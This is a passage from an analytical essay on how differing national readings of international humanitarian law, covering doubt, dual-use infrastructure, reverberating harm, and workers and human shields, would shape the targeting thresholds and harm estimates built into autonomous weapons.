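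Israel does not appear to have published a general position on attacking objects that only raise money, but its practice suggests a fairly broad view of what may be attacked. In October 2024 it bombed branches of Al-Qard al-Hassan, a Hezbollah-linked financial institution that it accused of funding the group's weapons.

The outcome of this dispute would determine which objects go on an autonomous weapon's target list. A tanker looks the same whoever profits from its load, so the weapon's sensors cannot establish whether an armed group depends on the income. People would have to answer that question before launch and take tankers off the list if the answer changed. Putting a refinery on the list also lowers the estimate of incidental harm, because the loss of the refinery itself no longer counts. This effect matters most for objects that civilians use.

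### What the treaty requires in case of doubt

Even states with identical lists may disagree about how sure an attacker must be that a particular object is on the list. If there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) of AP I requires the attacker to consider that person a civilian. Article 52(3) covers objects "normally dedicated to civilian purposes", such as houses, schools and places of worship. In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the enemy is not using such an object for military action.

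The presumption about objects does not cover vehicles or communications facilities, which often have both military and civilian uses, as the law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts point out in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of blog posts from the US Military Academy. It might therefore do little to restrain a weapon that hunts rocket launchers on lorries, although the rule on persons would still protect the drivers. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Schmitt and Schauss consider it self-evident that doubt can also rule out attacks on other kinds of object.

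Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption of civilian status. At the conference that drafted AP I, Belgium and the United Kingdom proposed treating people as civilians until there were "reasonable grounds" to suppose they were about to commit a hostile act. The delegates rejected this and also refused to exempt objects near the front line from the presumption.

Several states have since narrowed the rules for themselves. The United Kingdom and France declared on ratification that the presumption does not override a commander's duty to protect troops or preserve the military situation. The British manual adds that a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Under Norway's manual, the doubt is weighed against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking. Under Denmark's and Australia's manuals, people get the benefit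 of the doubt, but the Danish manual also describes cases in which the presumption does not apply.

The British and French exceptions do not fit autonomous weapons well. A soldier who hesitates may be killed, which is a good reason to tolerate more doubt, but a drone has no crew to protect. The exceptions would still apply where a drone defends soldiers on the ground, but would be hard to invoke for one searching alone behind enemy lines.

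Israel is not bound by the treaty rules. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law reports Israel's view that the presumption for objects applies only if the commander has "significant" doubt, not if there is just a slight possibility of error. That is close to the British position. Israel's Supreme Court set a stricter standard for people in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings. It placed a heavy burden of proof on the army and required thorough verification before an attack on a civilian for taking part in hostilities.

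The ICRC takes a less absolute position than the treaty wording suggests. It includes no separate rule on doubt in its study, but warns there that "one cannot automatically attack anyone who might appear dubious". In its 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in hostilities, it calls for as much certainty as is reasonably achievable in the circumstances. Relevant factors include the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to the attacker's forces or to protected people. Troop safety is therefore one factor among several, whereas under the British and French declarations it can override the presumption.

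### The American reversal of 2023

Until 2023, the US manual rejected the presumption. The 2016 text stated that under customary law "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". Commanders had to decide in good faith on the available information and could not attack on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations". The Defense Department believed that a presumption would require unrealistic certainty and encourage fighters to hide among civilians. In its report on the 1991 Gulf War, which *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* quotes, the department complained that a presumption shifts the burden of proving what a building is used for from the defender, who controls the building and knows its use, to the attacker.

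In July 2023 the department reversed its position. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Commanders need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is lawful. The manual says that what is reasonable depends on the circumstances, which include the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake, the risk to friendly forces and the military advantage.

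Articles of War's *The July 2023 Revision of the DoD Law of War Manual* describes the change as a move towards the AP I rules. Nasu and Watts think it goes further, because doubt triggers the presumption in AP I, while the US manual starts every decision from the presumption and applies it to every kind of object. They also find no clear legal basis for the reversal, and consider it unsettled whether customary international law includes a presumption.

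Other objections concern how soldiers will react. *DoD's law of war about-face* describes a hypothetical sergeant who enters a hostile town and, as instructed, presumes that the people in the street are civilians. Some are fighters in plain clothes, and they ambush her unit. The article argues that soldiers should instead presume nothing until they have facts. It also quotes Colonel Ted Richard of the US Air Force, who feared that lawyers would start to demand courtroom standards of proof from people who have seconds to decide.

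Supporters reply that little has changed in substance. Michael Meier, a US Army adviser on the law of war, argues that the new text reflects how American forces already treated civilians and brings the United States closer to its allies. William Boothby, a former senior lawyer in the Royal Air Force, summarizes Meier's case in a critical but favourable commentary in the same Articles of War series. Voss notes that the United States had already accepted the AP I wording on objects as part of a treaty on mines and booby traps, and argues that an attacker needs the same evidence under both versions because the old text already forbade attacks based on speculation. Caroline Krass, the department's General Counsel at the time, stressed that commanders could still act "at the speed of relevance".

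On autonomous weapons, the supporters have the better case. A machine cannot become less alert or misunderstand a legal term, and a weapon that uses a target profile already spares any object that doesn't match it. The argument about shifting the burden is harder to dismiss. An enemy can easily lower the weapon's confidence by painting a rocket launcher to look like a bread van, and a strict threshold gives the enemy more reason to do so.

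Protecting civilians also depends on more than the text of the manual. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, report that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the Pentagon gutted its programme for reducing civilian harm, though the reaction may lead to a partial restoration. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, examine whether a US missile strike on a school in Iran violated IHL. AP I expressly presumes schools to be civilian.

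### From doubt to a confidence threshold

Schmitt and Schauss give the most explicit account of how certain an attacker must be. In their view, an attack is lawful only if the value of the intended effect, multiplied by the probability of achieving it, is greater than the harm from a mistake, multiplied by the probability of that harm. Their full version also includes the probability that the weapon destroys what it hits and how strongly that destruction is linked to the intended effect.

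The formula becomes a threshold if the weapon is equally likely to destroy a military or a civilian object and destroying the right target is sure to have the intended effect. Let *p* be the probability that the identification is correct, *V* the value of hitting the right target and *U* the harm of hitting a civilian one. The condition is then *pV* > (1 − *p*)*U*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *U* / (*U* + *V*)

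If *U* and *V* are equal, the weapon needs more than 50 per cent confidence. If a mistake would be nine times as bad as a correct strike would be good, it needs more than 90 per cent. But if a correct strike would be four times as good as a mistake would be bad, it needs only more than 20 per cent, so it could destroy an object that is probably civilian.

Schmitt and Schauss do not intend anyone to apply the formula mechanically, and they accept that attackers may never act on speculation. The legal philosopher Adil Haque, whose approach they discuss, sets a firmer minimum. Under his approach, the attacker must reasonably believe that a person is a lawful target, on evidence that clearly outweighs the contrary evidence, and must be even more certain if the target is less important. A designer who used the formula would need a similar minimum.

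The national readings would move the threshold in different directions. The table shows the likely effects, which are inferences from the texts.

| Reading | Likely effect on the threshold *τ* |
|---|---|
| AP I, on its wording alone | High for people, houses and schools, with no stated level for vehicles |
| United Kingdom | Lower than the treaty wording suggests, and lower still when troops are in danger |
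| France | Lower when troops are in danger |
| Norway | Falls as the importance of the attack rises |
| Israel | Similar to the British level for objects, higher for civilians suspected of fighting |
| ICRC | Higher when the weapon has time to look again or a mistake would do great harm |
| United States, 2016 | Anything above speculation, depending on the circumstances |
| United States, 2023 | Probably similar to 2016, but with a clear duty to hold fire when information is missing |

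None of these states' manuals gives a percentage for how certain an attacker must be. Voss doubts that anyone could set levels of certainty before an operation, because what is reasonable depends heavily on the situation. Boothby adds that courtroom ideas of evidence and proof do not suit targeting. Even the American standards that sound exact use words rather than numbers. Ground forces in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" about a target, and a 2013 policy on counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields required "near certainty". Both standards were stricter than the law or could be adjusted as policy, so neither establishes a legal minimum.

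A numerical threshold would also work differently in different places. Suppose software correctly flags 95 per cent of rocket launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of civilian lorries. On a road where half the vehicles are launchers, 95 per cent of the flags will be correct. In a town where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, about 16 per cent will be correct. If a designer sets the threshold using tests on the road, the weapon will be far more dangerous to civilians in the town.

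Somebody still has to choose the numerical threshold of certainty at which an autonomous weapon may attack. A weapon cannot hold the "honest and genuine belief" described in the US manual. Boothby tentatively suggests that the duty of good faith falls on the people who buy, test, develop, install, activate and monitor such systems, and on their commanders. On that view, an engineer who sets the threshold at 0.8 shares a duty that the manuals describe mainly in terms of commanders and planners.

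## Dual-use objects and the services civilians depend on

A confidence threshold guards against misidentifying an object, but the identity of many targets is not in doubt. Two states may agree that a power station supplies both an army headquarters and a city and is a military objective, yet disagree about how much of the city's loss an attacker must count.

Such a station is a dual-use object, meaning that it serves both military and civilian functions. The term has no legal effect. According to a 2019 U.S. Army and Marine Corps handbook, objects are "either military objectives or they are not". Military objects can become dual-use too, for example when soldiers' families live in an army compound.

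States and lawyers disagree about whether military use of one part makes the whole object a military objective, whether the loss of civilian use counts as incidental harm, and how remote a consequence an attacker must consider. In an autonomous weapon, the answers largely determine what goes into *H*(*x*), the estimate of harm that the weapon compares with its limit.

### One floor of a tower

Suppose an armed group runs a command post on one floor of a block of flats. If only that floor is the military objective, the other flats are civilian objects and their destruction is incidental harm. If the whole block is the objective, an attacker might not count damage to the building as incidental harm, but would still have to count harm to the civilians inside.

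The American reading tends to treat the whole building as military. The Army and Marine Corps handbook states that housing combat troops in a civilian building "makes the building a military objective". It also lists "objects containing military objectives" among the things that are military by category.

Israel's practice suggests the same but is weaker evidence. In September 2025, its air force brought down several high-rise blocks in Gaza City after telling residents to leave, and the army said that Hamas was using the buildings. Those strikes fit a reading in which the whole tower is the target, but also one in which the target is a few rooms and the army considered the loss of the other flats proportionate.

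Gisel reports that the experts at the 2016 meeting in Quebec did not settle whether the military objective was the building, the flat or even a single room. Most thought that damage to the civilian part had to count under the proportionality rule in any case, a view the ICRC shares. They also held that only destroying the part in military use brings any military advantage, so an attacker cannot count the demolition of the rest as a gain. One expert disagreed, arguing that the entire building had become military and that, apart from people, only movable property such as the residents' belongings still counted.

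An autonomous weapon could apply one of these readings by accident, because the people who choose its map format may not realize that they are making a legal choice. If the map gives each building a single label, marking a block of flats as military removes every flat from the estimate of civilian harm. If the enemy is using one flat in a block of forty and the residents have all left, a weapon with this map records no wrecked homes, whereas one with a map of individual flats records up to thirty-nine.

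### Whether the loss of a service is harm

Unlike a building with separate military and civilian floors, a bridge or a power station serves both uses with the same structure. Some lawyers conclude that damage to it can never be incidental harm, since the law recognizes only military objectives and civilian objects. The drawback is that a fairly minor military use could then exclude damage to an object on which a whole town relies from the proportionality assessment.

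Most writers and the ICRC reject that conclusion. Schmitt and Widmar, for example, would count the harm to the object's civilian use (*Precision and Balance in the Contemporary Law of Targeting*, 2014). The experts in Quebec generally agreed, and many thought the point uncontroversial. They discussed a school that is also used as a barracks and arms depot while children still attend lessons, and a one-room building where forty displaced people shelter and one soldier hides weapons and sometimes sleeps. Most thought the civilian use could make an attack on either building disproportionate, depending on the circumstances. One expert found it hard to imagine an attack in a real operation being disproportionate if the only harm was to the target's civilian use.

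American documents are closer to the majority than the handbook's strict two-way classification might suggest. The 2013 US targeting doctrine requires planners to ensure that civilian need for electricity or telecommunications is "carefully balanced against the military benefits". Robinson and Nohle's *Proportionality and precautions in attack* (2017) quotes a 2014 State Department text on cyber attacks that refers directly to "harm to civilian uses of dual-use infrastructure". The Dutch manual requires a similar comparison when an attack would end an object's civilian function. Gisel also lists Norway's manual in support. The British manual tells commanders to consider the "foreseeable effects" of an attack, which is broad enough to include a lost service but does not settle whether it counts.

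The treaty text is the main obstacle to counting the loss of a service as civilian harm. Article 51(5)(b) of AP I lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, but not the loss of electricity, water or a river crossing. For this reason, one expert in Quebec would have counted the loss of a bridge only if it foreseeably led to one of the listed harms, such as the death of somebody who could not reach a hospital. Most of the others would have asked whether civilians used the bridge to reach their fields, work or vital supplies, and whether they had another route.

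Gillard (2018), in *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, proposes that some consequences that do not count as harm in themselves can still add weight to harm that does. Displacement, for example, is not on the list, but destroying homes should weigh more than destroying business premises because it drives people out. A designer could apply this by raising the weight *w* for a wrecked waterworks instead of adding a separate term for thirst.

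Statements about cyber operations give some indication of how states regard lost services. In a 2020 speech, Israel's deputy attorney general, Roy Schöndorf, said that an operation is an attack only if it is expected to cause physical damage, not just loss of function. New Zealand and Germany have published broader definitions that can include a loss of function. These statements are not directly about proportionality, but a state that does not regard lost function as damage would probably count the deaths that follow a blackout and not the blackout itself.

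Courts have not settled how proportionality applies to dual-use objects. In 1993, Bosnian Croat forces destroyed the Old Bridge at Mostar. Bosnian army units needed the bridge at the front, but it also carried food and medicine to a Muslim enclave. Trial judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2013 that the bridge was a military objective but that destroying it was disproportionate, partly because this cut off those supplies. In 2017 the appeals judges declined to convict anyone over the bridge. They reasoned that destroying a military objective could not be wanton destruction, and did not discuss whether the attack was disproportionate. Judge Fausto Pocar dissented, arguing that an object's status as a military objective cannot by itself justify destroying it.

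### How far the consequences run

Reverberating effects can pass through several steps. If a bomb disables a power station, the pumps at a waterworks may stop, people may drink from a river, and some of them may die of cholera weeks later and many kilometres away.

Gillard would count such deaths if they would not have happened without the attack and were reasonably foreseeable on the information that the attacker had or should have had. Gillard excludes harm that results from someone else's conduct rather than from the attack's physical effects. Time, distance and the number of steps in between do not exclude harm, but they can make it less likely and so reduce its weight. Gillard relies on the wording of the rule, which requires the military advantage to be "direct" but not the harm. The drafting history also supports this reading, since the conference that wrote AP I rejected attempts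 to limit the count to losses near the target.

The ICRC also uses reasonable foreseeability as its test. It expects planners to do everything feasible to obtain the information they need and to learn from their forces' past experience. Its *War in cities* (2017) adds that further damage to services already broken or run down will foreseeably hurt civilians more. Under that view, the harm value for a substation should rise as a war goes on.

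Critics of this broad approach doubt that anyone can predict indirect harm, though they rarely deny that it matters. Christopher Greenwood, a British international lawyer, set out the narrow view in a 2002 paper for states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons. He would have counted the danger from unexploded bomblets in the hours after an attack, but not the danger to civilians who return home later, because too much depends on who lets them return and who clears the ground. Another writer, whom Gisel quotes, suggested counting harm over "days and weeks but not months and years". One expert in Quebec would have counted only harm that was a single causal step from the attack.

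The US manual takes a middle course. It counts immediate or direct harm that an attacker can foresee, such as deaths very soon after an attack cuts power to a connected hospital. It excludes "remote" harm, such as jobs lost when an attacker destroys a tank factory, and says the attacker "would not be required to consider such loss". The manual justifies the exclusion on the grounds that remote harm is hard to predict and that the party that controls the civilians has primary responsibility for them. The US Navy's handbook uses nearly the same hospital example to illustrate "indirect effects", with a generating plant that supplies both a headquarters and a hospital.

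In practice, the American and ICRC readings therefore differ mainly in how long after an attack they count civilian harm. Both count the patient whose ventilator stops that night. The ICRC reading also counts a cholera death six weeks later if a reasonable planner could have foreseen it, but an American planner could probably classify that death as too remote to count.

Britain's present wording is closer to the ICRC's. The British manual gives the example of burning fuel flowing from a bombed depot into a residential area. That harm is quick and easy to foresee, so the example does not show how remote an effect Britain would still count. Australia's 2009 targeting doctrine separates collateral damage from "collateral effects", which include second- and third-order consequences and "should be a major, deliberate consideration in planning". Australian planners must therefore consider remote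 consequences, but the doctrine does not make clear whether all of these count in the legal comparison of civilian harm with military advantage.

The best evidence on this point for Germany, Denmark and New Zealand is a 2022 political declaration on explosive weapons in populated areas, which they endorsed along with the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It commits their armed forces to take into account the direct and indirect effects they can reasonably foresee. The declaration is not legally binding and does not specify how much weight these effects should have.

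Israel did not endorse that declaration, but it is a party to the CCW, whose members agreed by consensus in 2006 that the "foreseeable effects" of unexploded munitions are relevant to proportionality. Gillard records that Israel accepts the usual standard of reasonably available information. Neither point shows how long after an attack Israel would keep counting civilian harm.

Lawyers also disagree about whether an attacker may take likely repairs into account. A few of the experts in Quebec would have let an attacker assume that a damaged service will soon be working again, if that expectation is reasonable and honest. Most thought this too speculative, whoever was to make the repairs. They also thought it created a perverse incentive, because an enemy that repairs its waterworks quickly would make the next attack on them easier to justify. Gillard would count foreseeable repairs but give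 them little weight, and would give almost none to the prospect of help from aid agencies. The designers of a model of a power cut must take a position on this, because the model needs a figure for how long the cut lasts.

### The power station, the command post and the hospitals

The experts in Quebec tested their views by asking whether an attacker may destroy a power station on the outskirts of a city to cut off power to an enemy command post. The post lies in the crowded city centre, where a direct attack on it would be disproportionate. The station also supplies homes and hospitals.

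They generally agreed on the most serious consequences. Damage to the empty houses and the factory around the station counted, and so did the effects of the power cut on the hospitals and the drinking water system, because these could lead to injury or death. They regarded both as direct results of the attack, even though the hospitals might be at the other end of the city.

Agreement weakened as the effects became less deadly. Some experts would have counted anything that affected health, such as damaged sewers or food spoiling in refrigerators. Some would have counted the loss of heating where people might freeze, but a couple warned against exaggerating the effects of power cuts. One left out the general cost to businesses. Another left out the loss of access to social networks and the loss of air conditioning, even in a country as hot as Iraq.

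Participants at the meeting also considered a hospital that has generators and a week's fuel, when nobody knows whether more fuel will arrive. The commander can foresee that patients will be at risk but cannot say how many. The expert who raised this case thought the commander still had to consider them, and participants noted that using precise-looking methods to estimate damage does not excuse ignoring harm that is hard to measure.

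Gisel doesn't say whether the attack would be lawful, and the scenario gives too little information to decide. The answer depends on the value of silencing the post, which probably has its own generators, and on whether other stations could supply the hospitals. Robert Kolb, a law professor who advises the Swiss military, points out in the Lieber Institute's *Indirect or Reverberating Excessive Collateral Damage in Modern IHL* (2025) that spare capacity reduces both the harm to civilians and the attacker's gain. Shelling put Gaza's only power plant out of action in 2014, which stopped water pumps and sewage treatment and strained hospitals. If Gaza had had other plants, civilians would have lost less, but an attacker would also have gained less, because armed groups would have kept their electricity too.

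Past wars have made the consequences of attacking infrastructure much easier to foresee. Coalition bombing in 1991 cut Iraq's generating capacity to 15 per cent of its pre-war level, and one estimate attributes about 70,000 civilian deaths to the attacks on the power system. Kolb thinks commanders at the time may have been unable to foresee those deaths, but that no commander could claim that today. Morais Figueiredo (2026), a researcher at the UN's disarmament institute, describes the evidence of lasting harm from damaged infrastructure as extensive and robust. In 2003 the US-led coalition attacked Iraqi switching stations instead of power stations because they are easier to repair. One expert in Quebec suspected that this was policy and not a legal obligation, so it is weak evidence of what the United States believes the law requires.

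### Ukraine's electricity grid

Russia's missile and drone campaign against Ukraine's electricity system began in October 2022 and resumed in later winters. The grid powers arms factories, railways that carry troops, and millions of homes. Each power station or substation still has to meet both halves of the definition of a military objective, because the grid's military uses do not make the whole grid one.

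In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for four senior Russians over the strikes of the first winter. In March it named Sergei Kobylash, who had commanded the long-range bombers, and Viktor Sokolov, who had commanded the Black Sea Fleet. In June it added Sergei Shoigu, the former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the general staff. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe that the campaign included attacks on civilian objects. They added that even where installations may have been military objectives, the expected civilian harm would have been clearly excessive.

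That second finding supports the view that a power station's military use does not by itself make an attack on it lawful. It is also notable because the Rome Statute's test is harder to meet than AP I's. But a warrant needs only reasonable grounds, no court has tried the four men, and the published summaries leave out which consequences the judges counted and over what period. The finding could rest on hospitals losing heat and light in the first few days, which the American reading would also count, so it does not establish that deaths months later count.

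Public statements by attacking states tend to address only whether the target was a military objective. When Israel struck the Haziz power station near Sanaa in January 2025, its army described the station as a central source of energy for the Houthis' military activities. That is an argument for treating the station as a military objective, but it does not show what civilian harm the planners expected or how they weighed it.

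### What a weapon would have to know

An autonomous weapon above a substation can detect transformers, and perhaps a guard hut and a parked lorry. The image does not show which cables lead to a hospital, whether the hospital's generators work or how many patients depend on them. A better camera would not help, because this information is not at the target. It has to be stored on the weapon before launch or sent to it afterwards.

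Each link in the chain needs different knowledge.

| Link | What the model needs | Who is likely to know |
|---|---|---|
| From strike to broken equipment | Weapon effects and the layout of the site | Weapons specialists |
| From broken equipment to lost power | A map of the network, current loads and spare routes | Grid engineers |
| From lost power to lost services | Connected hospitals and pumps, their generators and fuel | Hospital and utility managers, aid agencies |
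| From lost services to deaths | Patient numbers, disease and temperature | Public health specialists |
| How long it all lasts | Spare parts, repair crews and enemy priorities | Engineers and intelligence analysts |

A simple model could combine these into a figure for expected deaths from a power cut:

*h* = Σⱼ *q*ⱼ × [*r*ⱼ(1) + *r*ⱼ(2) + … + *r*ⱼ(*T*)]

Here *q*ⱼ is the probability that the strike cuts off facility *j*, and *r*ⱼ(*t*) is the number of deaths expected there on day *t* if it does. *T* is the last day that the model counts, and Σⱼ is the sum over all facilities. The ICRC's reading has no fixed *T*, while the American one implies a fairly small value. Suppose a hospital has an 80 per cent chance of losing power. Its generators would last a week, after which one patient would die every two days until engineers restored the supply at the end of the third week. A model that stops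 after three days gives zero expected deaths, while one that runs to the end of the third week gives 0.8 × 14 × 0.5 = 5.6.

The data go out of date quickly. Engineers reroute power after every attack, so a substation that was one of several last week may be the only one left today. The effect of one strike can also depend on another. If two weapons each attack one of the two power lines supplying a town, each may calculate that the other line will keep the hospital running, and together they cut off its power. To avoid this, a weapon would need current data on what every other weapon on its side had hit or was about to hit, which is hard to arrange when the enemy is jamming communications.

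Designers must also decide what the model does when information is missing. Kolb argues that a commander in doubt need not assume the worst case and may go ahead if it is unclear whether the harm would be excessive. The ICRC's 1987 commentary on AP I holds that, in case of hesitation, "the interests of the civilian population should prevail". A designer who follows the commentary would enter a cautious estimate for an unmapped cable or make the weapon hold fire. Even on Kolb's view, the model should not automatically treat a blank field as zero, because planners must first use the information they can reasonably get. Gillard adds that an attacker who happens to have better information than the law demands must use it. So if a state's headquarters has a map of the hospital's power supply, the state could hardly defend launching a weapon without that map.

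For planned attacks, people can do most of this work beforehand. Coalition planners consulted refinery engineers before bombing oil facilities that Islamic State had captured, to make the damage easier to repair. A headquarters could calculate harm values for substations, load them into the weapon and set the values to expire after a few hours. The experts in Quebec agreed that commanders must consult specialists who are reasonably available, but disagreed about whether the law obliges armed forces to provide such specialists. Smaller states might be unable to calculate these harm values.

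Keeping power stations off the target list is simpler and would fit the ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature, but it does not remove the problem. If an enemy parks a rocket launcher beside a transformer, a weapon allowed to attack only launchers may still black out a hospital that neither its sensors nor its map can show.

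## Whose death or injury is counted

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I refers only to harm to civilians. States and lawyers disagree about how it applies to civilians who work in military objectives, civilians who willingly or unwillingly shield them, and members of the armed forces who are protected from attack, such as the wounded and medical staff. For example, if an attack cuts power to a military hospital, the ICRC would count the deaths of its patients, but the US Defense Department generally would not.

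In the decision rule, this dispute affects the term for expected deaths, which a designer could split by group:

*h*(deaths) = *s*₁*d*₁ + *s*₂*d*₂ + … + *s*ₙ*d*ₙ

Here *d*₁ is the number of deaths expected in one group and *s*₁ is the weight that a state gives to each death. The weight is 1 if each death counts in full, 0 if none counts, and a value in between if each counts in part. Suppose a strike on a munitions factory would probably kill six workers, and the state's limit for such a factory is four deaths. At a weight of 1, the total is six and the weapon holds fire. At 0.5, the total is three and the weapon may strike. At 0, it may strike however many workers are inside.

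### Workers in military objectives

The first edition of the US Law of War Manual, published in June 2015, appeared to give no weight to harm to civilians who knowingly work in a military objective, such as a munitions factory. It stated that such harm "would be understood not to prohibit attacks under the proportionality rule", because these workers had "assumed the risk" of incidental harm. Marty Lederman, a law professor who had worked at the Justice Department, found the same idea stated or implied in a dozen or more provisions. His Just Security article, *Troubling proportionality and rule-of-distinction provisions in the Law of War Manual*, explains that they also covered human shields, medical staff, wounded soldiers, prisoners of war and negotiators under a white flag.

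Lederman traced the idea to W. Hays Parks, a Pentagon lawyer who was mainly responsible for earlier drafts of the manual. Parks did not accept that proportionality was a customary rule, and in a 1983 paper he proposed not counting anyone killed while working in or right beside a lawful target. The 2015 manual accepted the rule but kept the exclusion. The only authority Lederman found for the exclusion was a sentence in the US Navy's 2007 handbook.

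His main objection was that the exclusion could leave the rule protecting almost nobody. The rule exists to protect civilians near lawful targets, and by 2016 most people near an Islamic State oil facility or safe house had reason to know that aircraft might bomb it. Just Security's *Defense Dept Law of War Manual and Its Unintended Readings* reports that the experts at the Quebec meeting also disagreed with the American text. It cites many authorities, including the British manual and Israel's Supreme Court, that treat munitions workers as civilians even though their factory is a lawful target.

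In November 2016 Jennifer O'Connor, the department's General Counsel, announced that a revision would include these workers in the count again. But she added that commanders could weigh the workers' "choice to support military operations", which in effect gives their lives less weight. Janina Dill, a scholar of the laws of war, replied that a civilian either counts as one civilian or is a lawful target. Lederman, Oona Hathaway and Michael Schmitt knew of no state practice that supported giving some civilians' lives less weight than others'.

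The December 2016 revision requires anyone assessing a planned attack to "consider such workers" and to take feasible precautions for them. Its passage on workers omits O'Connor's caveat. In Just Security's *Thoughts on Distinction and Proportionality in the December 2016 Revision* (2016), Lederman praised the deletion of the old exclusion as the best change in the new edition, but he thought the manual still showed signs of giving these workers less weight. Under another section, a defender's responsibility for employing civilians in a military objective "is a factor that may be considered" in deciding whether the harm is excessive, even if the defender has done nothing unlawful. A footnote also quotes a commentary on AP I that casts doubt on whether injuries to such workers weigh as heavily as injuries to other civilians.

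Defense Department officials said at a briefing that readers should not assume the department agreed with the footnotes. The manual does not include this caveat, so a military lawyer who reads the text and footnotes together could reasonably conclude that workers count for less. The July 2023 revision dealt mainly with verifying targets, so it probably left these passages unchanged.

Giving some deaths or injuries less weight has some academic support. A handbook edited by the German lawyer Dieter Fleck calls the question "not yet answered" and suggests that soldiers' common sense may favour a lower weight. But this is a prediction about what soldiers would find reasonable, not evidence that states have accepted such a rule.

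### Civilians whom the enemy uses as shields

Under AP I, armed forces must not use civilians to shield military objectives, but a breach does not release the other side from its own duties to civilians. Shields may be under guard, or they may not know that fighters have moved in beneath them. Nearly everyone now accepts that harm to such people counts in the proportionality assessment, but there is disagreement about whether the enemy's wrongdoing can reduce the weight it is given.

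The 2015 US manual gave human shields no weight, whether voluntary or coerced, on the grounds that a rule allowing shields to prevent attacks "would perversely encourage the use of human shields". Under the 2016 text, shields who are not taking a direct part in hostilities instead "must be considered as civilians" when a commander assesses an attack. The section that lets an attacker take the defender's responsibility into account mentions workers and voluntary shields but not coerced ones, so coerced shields seem to have full weight. In Just Security's *Human Shields in the (Updated) Dept of Defense's Law of War Manual*, Adil Haque objects that something so important should not depend on an omission.

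The British manual leaves more room for giving less weight to harm to human shields. One passage requires attackers to consider proportionality even where the enemy uses shields, but counts it "in favour of the attackers" if the defenders have endangered civilians by mixing them with military targets. Another says that "the enemy's unlawful activity may be taken into account" when judging whether the harm was proportionate. Neither passage distinguishes willing shields from unwilling ones.

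Haque doubts that these passages are instructions to attackers. Their phrasing resembles a passage in a book by Anthony Rogers, the manual's general editor, about what "any tribunal dealing with the matter" should weigh. On this view, a court might treat an attacker more leniently afterwards, but a commander could not assume a reduced weight when planning the attack. A weapon's setting takes effect before the attack, so if Haque is right, a British designer should use a weight of 1. His reading suits the second passage, which is in the past tense, better than the first, which refers to the legality of attacks in general. The British position therefore remains uncertain until the revised manual appears.

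The ICRC gives full weight to people whom fighters physically force to provide cover in close combat. Under its guidance on direct participation in hostilities, they remain protected from direct attack, and attackers must include them in the proportionality assessment. Israel's Supreme Court similarly regarded civilians forced to act as shields as victims in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings. Lederman also cites an Israeli military report on the 2014 Gaza war as evidence that Israel rejects the idea that people near a target have accepted the risk. Neither the judgment nor the report clearly rules out giving less weight to harm to shields because the enemy acted wrongfully.

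Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force lawyer, argues against giving full weight to harm to civilians used as shields in Just Security's *A Squarable Circle*. In August 2016, hundreds of Islamic State fighters escaped from Manbij in Syria by placing civilians among a convoy of 500 vehicles, and the Pentagon said it had held fire for fear of hitting the civilians. Dunlap argues that the fighters who escaped would harm other civilians, and that each success encourages the tactic.

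Dunlap's compromise would count every shield but treat discouraging the use of shields as part of the military advantage. In the decision rule, this raises the limit *L*(*A*) and leaves the weight at 1. A strike that kills many shields could then be lawful if it could reasonably be expected to save more civilians later in the war. Haque replies that the proportionality rule recognizes only concrete and direct advantages, and that speculation about deterring future crimes is neither. He also denies that blaming the defender reduces the attacker's responsibility, since both can be fully responsible for their choices.

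Dunlap's concern about incentives is serious, but his remedy would work badly as a setting in an autonomous weapon. A weapon over a convoy cannot estimate whether killing the civilians there will change the enemy's behaviour next month. Commanders would have to predict that before launch, without yet knowing how many people the prediction would apply to.

### Civilians who choose to act as shields

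Civilians who take a direct part in hostilities lose their protection for as long as they do so. An attacker may target them and does not have to count their deaths as incidental harm. If voluntary shielding is direct participation, voluntary human shields therefore have no weight in the proportionality assessment.

The argument for giving voluntary human shields no weight is that they help to defend a target, much as an air-defence battery does. Dunlap asks how someone who deliberately protects a military objective could not be taking part in hostilities. Israel's Supreme Court accepted in 2006 that civilians are taking part if they shield fighters of their own free will and out of support for the fighters' organization.

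Under the ICRC's narrower test, voluntary human shields take a direct part in hostilities only if they physically obstruct the attack. People who link arms across a street can do this by stopping a patrol, but people on a roof protect the building from bombing only because the law restrains the attacker. Some experts would also treat such a legal obstacle as participation. On that view, the people on the roof obstruct the attack only if their deaths count in the proportionality assessment, yet obstructing it would make them participants, whose deaths do not count.

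Bouchié de Belle (2008) goes further than the ICRC and argues that voluntary human shields never take a direct part in hostilities, so the proportionality rule applies to them as it does to other civilians. For a weapon that attacks from the air, this view and the ICRC's test nearly always lead to the same setting of 1, which counts a volunteer's death or injury in full.

The American position has shifted. O'Connor said in November 2016 that neither willing nor unwilling shields "would be considered to be directly participating in hostilities", and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US War Manual Clarifies Rules on Human Shields* presented this as the new rule. But the manual text published in December allows a commander to decide, on the facts of a case, that voluntary shields are taking a direct part in hostilities and so give them no weight. Otherwise the commander must count them, but may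 treat the enemy's use of them as a factor that reduces their weight, though how far is not specified. A Pentagon official told Dunlap that the department had not abandoned the idea behind the deleted 2015 paragraph, which suggests that the change may be smaller than it looks.

The British manual does not make clear whether voluntary human shields lose their protection as civilians. The UK Ministry of Defence's *The Manual of the Law of Armed Conflict Amendment 4* (2011) restates the general rule that civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but the amended paragraph does not mention shields.

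### Wounded soldiers and military medical staff

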